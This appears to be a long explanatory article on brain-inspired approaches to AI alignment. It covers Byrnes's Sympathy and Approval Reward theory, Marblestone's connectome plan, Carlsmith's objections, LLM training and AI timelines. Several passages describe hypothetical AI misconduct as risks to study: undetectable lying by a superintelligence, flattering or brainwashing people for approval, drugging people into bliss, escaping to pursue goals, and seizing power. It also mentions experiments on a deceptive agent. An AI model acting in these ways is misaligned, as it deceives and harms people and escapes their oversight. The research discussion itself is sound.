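Byrnes would leave out both rewards that concern enemies, which in the formula means never letting *f* become negative. He doesn't think this would make an AI too soft on bullies, because sympathy for their victims is reason enough to stop them.

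Mineault, Marblestone and colleagues had proposed something similar on a larger scale in *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024), a survey of ways neuroscience could help. One of their ideas was to infer the brain's loss functions and give an AI only the ones people want it to have. Byrnes has since said which rewards he would keep, but he chose them based on theory and everyday experience, and the circuits behind them are still hypothetical.

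His work also suggests that the choice will be difficult. In his theory, people recognise feelings in others with predictors trained on their own feelings, so an AI that had never felt spite might not recognise it in anyone else. He considers giving the AI a little spite, perhaps only during training, or finding a method that doesn't copy the brain.

It is even harder to remove the bad effects of Approval Reward. It makes people proud of being honest, but it also makes them flatter their superiors and take credit for other people's work. If the same reward produces both the honesty and the flattery, developers can't remove the flattery and keep the honesty.

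### Three ingredients for a machine

In his July 2026 notes, Byrnes lists what programmers would need in order to build these rewards into an AI. They would first need to find and label the AI's concepts of human emotions, so that the reward function can detect when the AI thinks somebody is happy. One option is to give the AI human-like emotions and copy the brain's method. Byrnes leans towards another, in which the AI forms its own concepts of people's feelings by watching many videos of them, and programmers then look for those concepts inside it. Either approach would be easier with a detailed model of human emotions, which doesn't exist.

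The AI also has to apply these concepts when it notices or thinks about people. Ordinary machine learning can supply detectors for faces and voices, and programmers could reward the AI for paying attention to people.

Finally, these thoughts have to trigger Sympathy and Approval Reward. Videos might be enough for sympathy, but approval requires real people who respond to what the AI does. The programmers could choose whose approval matters to the AI, which Byrnes notes parents can't do for their teenagers.

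### What could go wrong

An AI with only Sympathy Reward would want people to feel good, and the surest way to achieve that might be to strap everyone to a table and give them heroin. Humans have a weaker form of this motive. According to *Social drives 1*, sympathy gives people some motive to slip an unhappy friend a magic antidepressant against the friend's wishes, but Approval Reward usually stops them.

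Byrnes uses a dialogue between an optimist and a pessimist to consider whether respect for social norms would also stop an AI from drugging people into bliss. The pessimist expects the AI's desire for people to be blissful to win in the end, because the AI could gradually change the norms until people accepted the drugs. The optimist replies that an AI with foresight would notice where this was leading and disapprove. The optimist also argues that there should be a safe range for the strength of sympathy, since it does nothing at zero strength and overwhelms everything else at very high strength. The pessimist mostly concedes this but says nobody knows where the range is. Byrnes concludes that the problem could still occur in practice, although he no longer thinks it is unsolvable in principle.

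Another risk is that the AI will care about the wrong things. If its detectors are too narrow, it may be as indifferent to people as people are to bacteria, and if they are too broad, it may spend resources on the welfare of teddy bears. Getting the detectors right at the start might not be enough. Sympathy makes other people's suffering unpleasant, so an AI with this drive would have the same incentive as people to avoid feeling it. People do this by ignoring those who suffer, or by deciding that they are enemies or don't matter.

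The most serious worry is that Approval Reward may not restrain a very powerful AI. When Byrnes is tempted to lie, he imagines being caught and feeling ashamed. His pessimist argues that a superintelligent AI could find lies that nobody would ever detect, so it would never imagine being caught. If so, Approval Reward would produce good behavior only among agents who can catch and shame each other.

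The optimist replies that fear of being caught doesn't fully explain Byrnes's honesty. He dreads being caught even in lies that the other person wouldn't mind, yet he will happily annoy people by disagreeing in public if he is sure he's right. He cares about living up to his picture of himself. People can also be moved by how they would look to Jesus or to a cartoon character, and no amount of power would let them brainwash a cartoon character into admiring them. The pessimist answers that people behave badly when they have unchecked power or lose contact with others, so pride may depend on regular contact with real people who can object.

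Byrnes thinks some motives of this kind would survive extreme power, but only with the right setup. At the end of 2025, his biggest concern about the plan was probably that human social drives might have good effects only in an agent that runs at human speed and lives in a human society with some balance of power. The agent might need those conditions for as long as it runs. An AI that thinks much faster than people and could overpower them would meet neither condition.

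### When to stop training the reactions

Thought Assessors also pose a dilemma. Suppose programmers train the AI's Thought Assessor for honesty on labelled examples of honest and dishonest behaviour. Its output works like a gut reaction and influences what the AI wants.

If the training continues indefinitely, the AI will eventually face situations where the labels no longer match what the programmers meant. For example, new technology might let it mislead people in ways that the labelling system marks as honest. But if the training stops, the AI's world model will keep changing. The concepts that the assessor responds to will change meaning, and it will react to the wrong things.

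Byrnes has gone back and forth between the two options because each has a flaw. He now leans towards continuing to update, partly because human values already work this way and partly because the AI could use its foresight to protect the values that matter to it. That protection helps only if the AI's values are already good when it begins.

### An AI that takes pride in the truth

Byrnes tentatively favours an AI that wants to understand the dangers of superintelligence and tell people what their options are. It could read everything ever published, but it would talk to people instead of acting on its conclusions. He calls it a "truth-seeking disagreeable nerd AGI". He writes that he hates the plan and expects it to fail, but that every other plan he can think of seems worse.

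Byrnes sees two ways for an agent to become proud of being honest. In the first, it admires people who value honesty and wants their approval. But approval depends on how the agent appears, and he thinks an AI would learn to seem honest before it learned to be honest. The second starts with an innate dislike of confusion. An agent that enjoys understanding things will come to like people who share their insights, and Approval Reward will then make it want to be the kind of agent those people would admire. Byrnes explains his own scruples about honesty this way, though he is still unsure about parts of the mechanism. He acknowledges that an AI modelled on his own temperament may appeal to him because it is familiar.

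Even a truthful AI might not help if people ignored its advice. It also has to care about the future enough to work on the important problems, but not so much that it might escape and try to solve them itself. Byrnes thinks some humans manage this, so an AI might too.

### What more brain data would add

By the beginning of 2025, Byrnes had largely moved on from neuroscience to applying what he had learned to alignment. He had published the circuit and saw diminishing returns in puzzling over the brain. He found the alignment work much harder because there are no brain-like AGIs to experiment on, whereas in neuroscience he could check an idea against plenty of experiments.

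This is a problem for Marblestone because better brain maps won't remove the difficulty if it lies mainly in knowing what human drives would do inside an AI. The maps can't settle the worry about power in any case, since every brain available for mapping belongs to an animal that lives at normal biological speed among others about as powerful as itself.

Byrnes was tired of theorising from existing research, but in January 2026 he still gave reverse-engineering human social instincts his highest priority rating. He also left room for new data to help. A footnote in the July notes suggests that a complete human connectome, with a great deal of interpretation, might yield the missing model of emotions. That is a much larger project than Marblestone's proposal, which would map only the Steering Subsystem in humans.

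Byrnes next wants to study why some people turn out honest and considerate and others don't. He suspects that the same innate drives differ in strength from person to person, and plans to begin with existing research on personality. One map would also be of limited help here, because testing the idea with connectomes would require mapping many human brains.

### Safe motives that aren't human

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith doubts that safe motives have to resemble human ones. He argues this in an essay responding to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, whose book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) predicts that AIs will develop strange drives that lead to catastrophe. Carlsmith agrees that the drives may be strange, and that an AI with enormous power would ruin the future if it pursued even slightly wrong long-term goals. But he thinks developers should aim for AIs that follow instructions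 and refuse chances to seize power, which is a less demanding target.

Carlsmith's argument depends on the difference between judging outcomes and judging actions. An agent that wants less lying in the world might tell one lie to prevent five, while an agent that refuses to lie will refuse now even if it will tell five lies later as a result. Carlsmith wants AIs to treat seizing power the way the second agent treats lying. The motive behind the refusal could be quite alien as long as it worked in the situations the AI actually faced, and developers could make those situations safer by limiting what the AI can do. He compares this with image classifiers, which make mistakes no human would make but are still reliable enough to use.

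Byrnes also wants motives that concern actions and not only outcomes, but he disagrees about where they could come from. He believes that in a brain-like AGI they would have to develop from pride, and therefore from something like Approval Reward. He argues that an AI that simply wanted people's approval now would flatter them, and one that wanted their eventual approval would brainwash them.

Carlsmith concedes that an AI that must not lie but badly wants some outcome will look for a route that doesn't technically involve lying, and that alien motives make it harder for people to predict what an AI will do in a new situation. He calls it "extremely dangerous" to rely on smarter-than-human AIs with such motives, and if developers had to do it, he would want them to stop as soon as possible. He mainly places his hopes in systems of intermediate ability, which could help with safety research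 before anyone builds something more powerful.

He can point to current AIs, which learn what people mean by honesty from human writing and often behave well in situations their developers did not train them for. The AI Byrnes imagines would also know what honesty means, but according to Byrnes it would have no reason to value honesty unless a programmer gave it one.

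## Whether the work fits today's AI and can arrive in time

Carlsmith's argument draws on AIs that already exist, the most capable of which are LLMs. Researchers can look inside an LLM, change how they train it and soon see whether it behaves better. They can't yet do this with brain-like AGI. If the AIs that matter turn out to be LLMs or similar systems, a theory of the hypothalamus may be of little use.

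Direct work on LLMs has already had some success. In *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026), Kutasov and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic trained older versions of its LLM, Claude, to advise people on ethical dilemmas, and the models' own misbehaviour on one test of fictional dilemmas fell to about zero. Training on cases like those in the test also improved scores on it, but separate audits of models trained this way showed no improvement. Jack Lindsey of Anthropic's interpretability team wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) that alignment training "often generalizes poorly". These methods are incomplete, but researchers can test and improve them now.

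### How far Marblestone and Byrnes doubt LLMs

Marblestone accepts much of the objection. He writes in Asterisk that many AI researchers believe a large enough LLM would store so much knowledge that it wouldn't need to keep learning, and could predict well without a world model built into its design. If they are right, he writes, Byrnes's model of the brain has little relevance to AI safety.

Patel pointed out that researchers were already making progress by inspecting ordinary neural networks. Marblestone replied that they can inspect LLMs because LLMs exist, but nobody can inspect the brain-like algorithm he expects AI to converge on eventually. This is a good reason to study brains if AI is heading toward such an algorithm, but he doesn't firmly believe that it is, and said he had no "super strong claim that LLMs can't do it". His doubts about LLMs came mostly from how little they resemble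 brains. If planning systems like AlphaZero, which taught itself chess and Go, had produced GPT-5's abilities, he would have felt that theory and results agreed. Since LLMs produced them instead, he was unsure what to think.

Byrnes is much more confident that LLMs will fall short. In *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”*, he says they are nowhere near being able to found a company and build it up over several years to a billion dollars in annual revenue with no human help. He also doesn't think billions of LLMs could develop language, science and a $100 trillion economy from scratch, as humans did, even in thousands of years, because LLMs learn language only from people who already have it.

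This position has since become harder to hold, because Byrnes expected LLMs to level off before they reached his standard for AGI, and through 2026 they kept improving quickly. He admits that it is tricky to predict from the limit he has in mind what future LLMs will or won't do, so it is hard to say what would prove him wrong.

He also doubts that inspection would make a brain-like AGI safe once it existed. Its world model might contain millions of entries, some as hard to put into words as a good salesperson's instincts, and the entries would keep changing as the AGI learned. A company that kept pausing its AI to examine it could lose to a less careful competitor.

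### Where an LLM's abilities come from

In July 2026, Byrnes argued that LLMs still owe most of their abilities to imitative learning, which trains a model to reproduce examples, mostly written by people. Companies then add reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems whose answers a program can check, and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers.

His main argument compares how much information the two methods supply for the same amount of computing. In imitative learning, the correct answer follows every token, which is a word or piece of a word. In reinforcement learning, the model may write thousands of tokens before it gets a verdict on its answer, and a yes-or-no verdict carries at most one bit. Suppose that a token of text supplies one bit on average and that each attempt at a problem takes 10,000 tokens. Imitative learning then supplies 10,000 times as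 much information per token. Byrnes similarly estimates that if reinforcement learning took up half the computing, it might supply only 0.01% of the information.

He also gives an example with invented probabilities. A network that produces random tokens might complete a task once in 10¹⁰⁰ attempts. Imitative learning might raise that to once in a thousand, and reinforcement learning might raise it to 90%. The first improvement takes about 322 doublings of the probability and the second about 10. Byrnes agrees that the last 10 doublings make the difference between a useless system and a useful one.

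The experimental evidence is mixed. Yue and colleagues found in 2025 that models without this reinforcement learning could generally solve the same problems as models with it, given enough attempts. Liu and colleagues reported that year that reinforcement learning had produced solutions the original models never found. Byrnes replies that the trained models may simply use their old ideas more reliably, without having any new ones. If a problem needs 20 correct steps in a row, a model that gets each step right 10% of the time will succeed on average once in 10²⁰ attempts, while one that gets each step right 95% of the time will succeed in about 36% of them. He also warns that these experiments used older and weaker models than the best of 2026.

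Some readers objected that a count of bits reveals little about an AI's goals. An LLM learns from text which pastry a particular bakery is known for, but this doesn't affect its safety. Its goals might take very little information to specify, so a small amount of reinforcement learning could change what matters most for safety. Byrnes found this view reasonable but added that LLMs also learn goals from text. For example, a model trained only on human writing will continue "I'm cold" with a plan to put on a coat.

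The readers' objection resembles Marblestone's own argument about the genome, that a short reward function can direct a very large learner. It also gives his research a possible use even if LLMs remain dominant. Byrnes believes LLMs get a roughly human character from imitation and that reinforcement learning gradually dilutes it, at a rate nobody knows. If companies keep adding reinforcement learning, they will increasingly need to know which rewards produce decent motives. But the best rewards for an LLM might have nothing to do with the hypothalamus, because an LLM, unlike a newborn's cortex, starts with a great deal of knowledge about human values.

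### Borrowing from biology sooner

Some ideas from neuroscience can be tried on today's networks. Marblestone described one to Patel that he thinks he first saw in a blog post by the writer Gwern. A network learning to tell cats from dogs would also learn to predict the brain activity of a person looking at the same picture. This might lead it to represent animals as people do and make it harder to fool. The main obstacle is a shortage of brain recordings, since phones can't collect them.

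The company AE Studio moved from brain-computer interfaces to alignment research in search of quicker methods. Its founder, Judd Rosenblatt, had funded the interface work with profits from a software consulting business, partly in the hope of making people clever enough to solve alignment. According to *Biologically Inspired AI Alignment*, an episode of The Cognitive Revolution podcast with Rosenblatt and his colleague Mike Vaiana, the company concluded that AGI might be only a few years away and that its interface work would not help in time. It also surveyed alignment researchers, most of whom thought the field was not on course to solve the problem before powerful AI arrived.

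Within months, AE Studio had results from two methods that borrow from human psychology. One trained a network to predict its own internal states as well as do its task, which made those states simpler. The other reduced the difference between how an AI represents itself and how it represents others, which made a deceptive AI agent honest again. In Byrnes's theory of sympathy, people also understand others through machinery they use for themselves, but AE Studio did not need a map of that machinery to try the idea. This counts against waiting for connectomes, although a method that works on one deceptive agent may fail on a more capable one.

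### How much time is left

Patel asked Marblestone how soon powerful AI would have to arrive for the research to stop being useful. Marblestone said the work was "not super practical and relevant" in an AI 2027 scenario. *AI 2027* is a forecast that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, in which AI systems take over AI research during 2027 and soon become far more capable than people. Marblestone thought a connectome by then might change a few details at most.

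His own guess in December 2025 was about ten years. He thought the maps could be ready by then, but only with "a really big push". In Asterisk he wrote that the work would need several very large brain-mapping projects and new research groups, and would probably take more than a few years even then. Byrnes expects superintelligent brain-like AGI in 5 to 25 years, though he says it could come sooner or later. The early end of his range would leave very little time for the project, which still has to raise most of its money.

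AI has advanced quickly since that conversation. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, measures the length of tasks that AI can complete with a 50% success rate, based on how long they would take a skilled person. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that this length had reached up to 27 hours and was doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate, it would reach about 2,700 hours in another two years, more than a year of full-time work.

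Mathematics is an even clearer example. Marblestone sits on the board of the group that develops Lean, a programming language for writing proofs that a computer can check. He told Patel that he didn't know whether machines would prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about where a certain function equals zero. In August 2026, Anthropic described a failed attempt by an unreleased version of Claude, which still raised the share of the zeros known to obey the hypothesis from at least 41.6% to at least 67.2%.

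Three months later, Levent Alpöge and Claude solved the problem with a proof that Alpöge released on 20 November as 17 million lines of Lean (Williams, 2026, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*). The next day, the Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof as correct. Convergent Research's *Lean FRO*, whose board includes Marblestone, was among the organisations that endorsed the statement.

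The proof about prime numbers matters here mainly because it shows that success can follow a failed attempt with little warning. It doesn't show that an LLM could run a company for years. According to Byrnes, mathematics suits LLMs especially well because it offers plenty of human reasoning to imitate and answers that a computer can check.

AI is also speeding up its own development. According to Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) found that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's own work probably caused most of the increase. Mowshowitz puts this several months ahead of the *AI 2027* forecast. OpenAI said in *Research acceleration*, in September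 2026, that it aimed to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

This shortens the time available even if Byrnes is right about LLMs. If LLMs reach superintelligence on their own, the neuroscience will arrive too late or address the wrong kind of system. If they stall, they may still help engineers invent the brain-like AI that replaces them, which could leave much less than the ten years Marblestone allowed for the maps.

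### Whether AI could speed up the neuroscience

The same systems could help neuroscientists. Better software could trace cells in the images used to build a connectome, with fewer human corrections. AI could also search the literature for evidence about particular circuits, as Byrnes has done by hand, or write simulations of his proposed mechanisms.

Experiments on animals are harder to speed up. Dulac's laboratory had to keep mice apart for up to five days to study their loneliness, and faster analysis would not have shortened that wait. Laboratories also have to breed the animals, prepare the tissue and run the microscopes. More money could buy more equipment and let laboratories run more experiments at once, but comparing several species would still require suitable brains from each.

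The hardest part may be deciding what the data mean for an AI. METR's tests suggest that models are weaker at this sort of judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the tests useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. No tool can check a reward function for kindness the way Lean checks a proof. If this gap persists, AI will speed up building powerful systems more than choosing good motives for them. The gap could also close quickly, and then a few months of AI research might accomplish what Marblestone expected to take years.

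### The case for hedging

Byrnes thinks it is worth preparing for brain-like AGI without being sure that it is coming. Nobody has built AGI yet, so nobody knows what kind of algorithm it will use, and he wants different safety researchers to plan for different possibilities. He considers the brain-like case far more neglected than the LLM case. He also mocks people who refuse to prepare for a catastrophe until they are more than 99.9% certain it will happen, an attitude he calls a reversal of Pascal's wager.

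Some invented figures show how the argument works. Suppose there is a 0.3 chance that the decisive AI is brain-like. If it is, suppose there is a 0.3 chance that useful results about social drives come first, and if they do, a 0.2 chance that the results transfer to the machine. The chance that the research matters is then

0.3 × 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.018, or 1.8%.

The second figure should be the chance that the maps arrive in time if the decisive AI is brain-like, not the chance that they arrive before any powerful AI. If LLMs level off, as Byrnes expects, there will probably be more time. Faster AI progress can still lower this figure, and a drop from 0.3 to 0.1 would reduce the total to 0.6%.

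A 1.8% chance could be well worth paying for when the danger is that an AI kills everyone, but funders also need to know what the same money would achieve in other research on that danger. Marblestone points out to Patel that a few billion dollars is small beside the trillions going into computer chips. The world can therefore afford the maps, but they may still not be the best use of a safety budget. A few theorists like Byrnes cost far less, and because so few people work on the problem, one more could make a noticeable difference.

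The maps would also have uses outside AI. In Asterisk, Marblestone suggests that addiction, obsessive-compulsive disorder and depression may involve faults in the brain's internal training signals. Funders of medicine or basic science could therefore pay for part of the work, and safety funders would have to justify only the rest.

### The risk of speeding up dangerous AI

Better knowledge of the brain could also do harm. Byrnes believes that the cortex runs a learning algorithm more powerful than an LLM's, that nobody yet understands it, and that somebody will eventually copy or reinvent it. Research that revealed the algorithm before anyone knew how to give good motives to an AI that uses it would make dangerous AI arrive sooner.

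Byrnes replies that researchers can study social drives without working out how the cortex learns. Knowing what the brain finds rewarding mostly wouldn't help people build more capable AI, whereas knowing how it updates its world model or evaluates plans would. He points to high-functioning sociopaths, who seem to lack many ordinary social instincts and can still be intelligent and charming. Curiosity is an exception, an innate drive that probably does make an agent more capable. Byrnes also sees a small chance that an explanation of social drives would reveal something dangerous about learning, and says he would probably withhold that part.

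Another worry is that someone will copy a social reward function carelessly and create an AI that torments people instead of ignoring them. Byrnes thinks programmers will probably give AIs motives that relate to human values in some distorted way anyway, and he would rather they understood what they were doing. He expects publication to reduce this risk on balance, although he says reasonable people can disagree.

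These replies apply better to Byrnes's own research than to Marblestone's larger plan. Marblestone wants connectomes partly to find out which learning algorithm the cortex uses, and he has described mapping the mouse brain as an open-source project. Anyone could then use the maps to look for that algorithm. Researchers could reduce the risk by mapping the hypothalamus and brainstem before the cortex.
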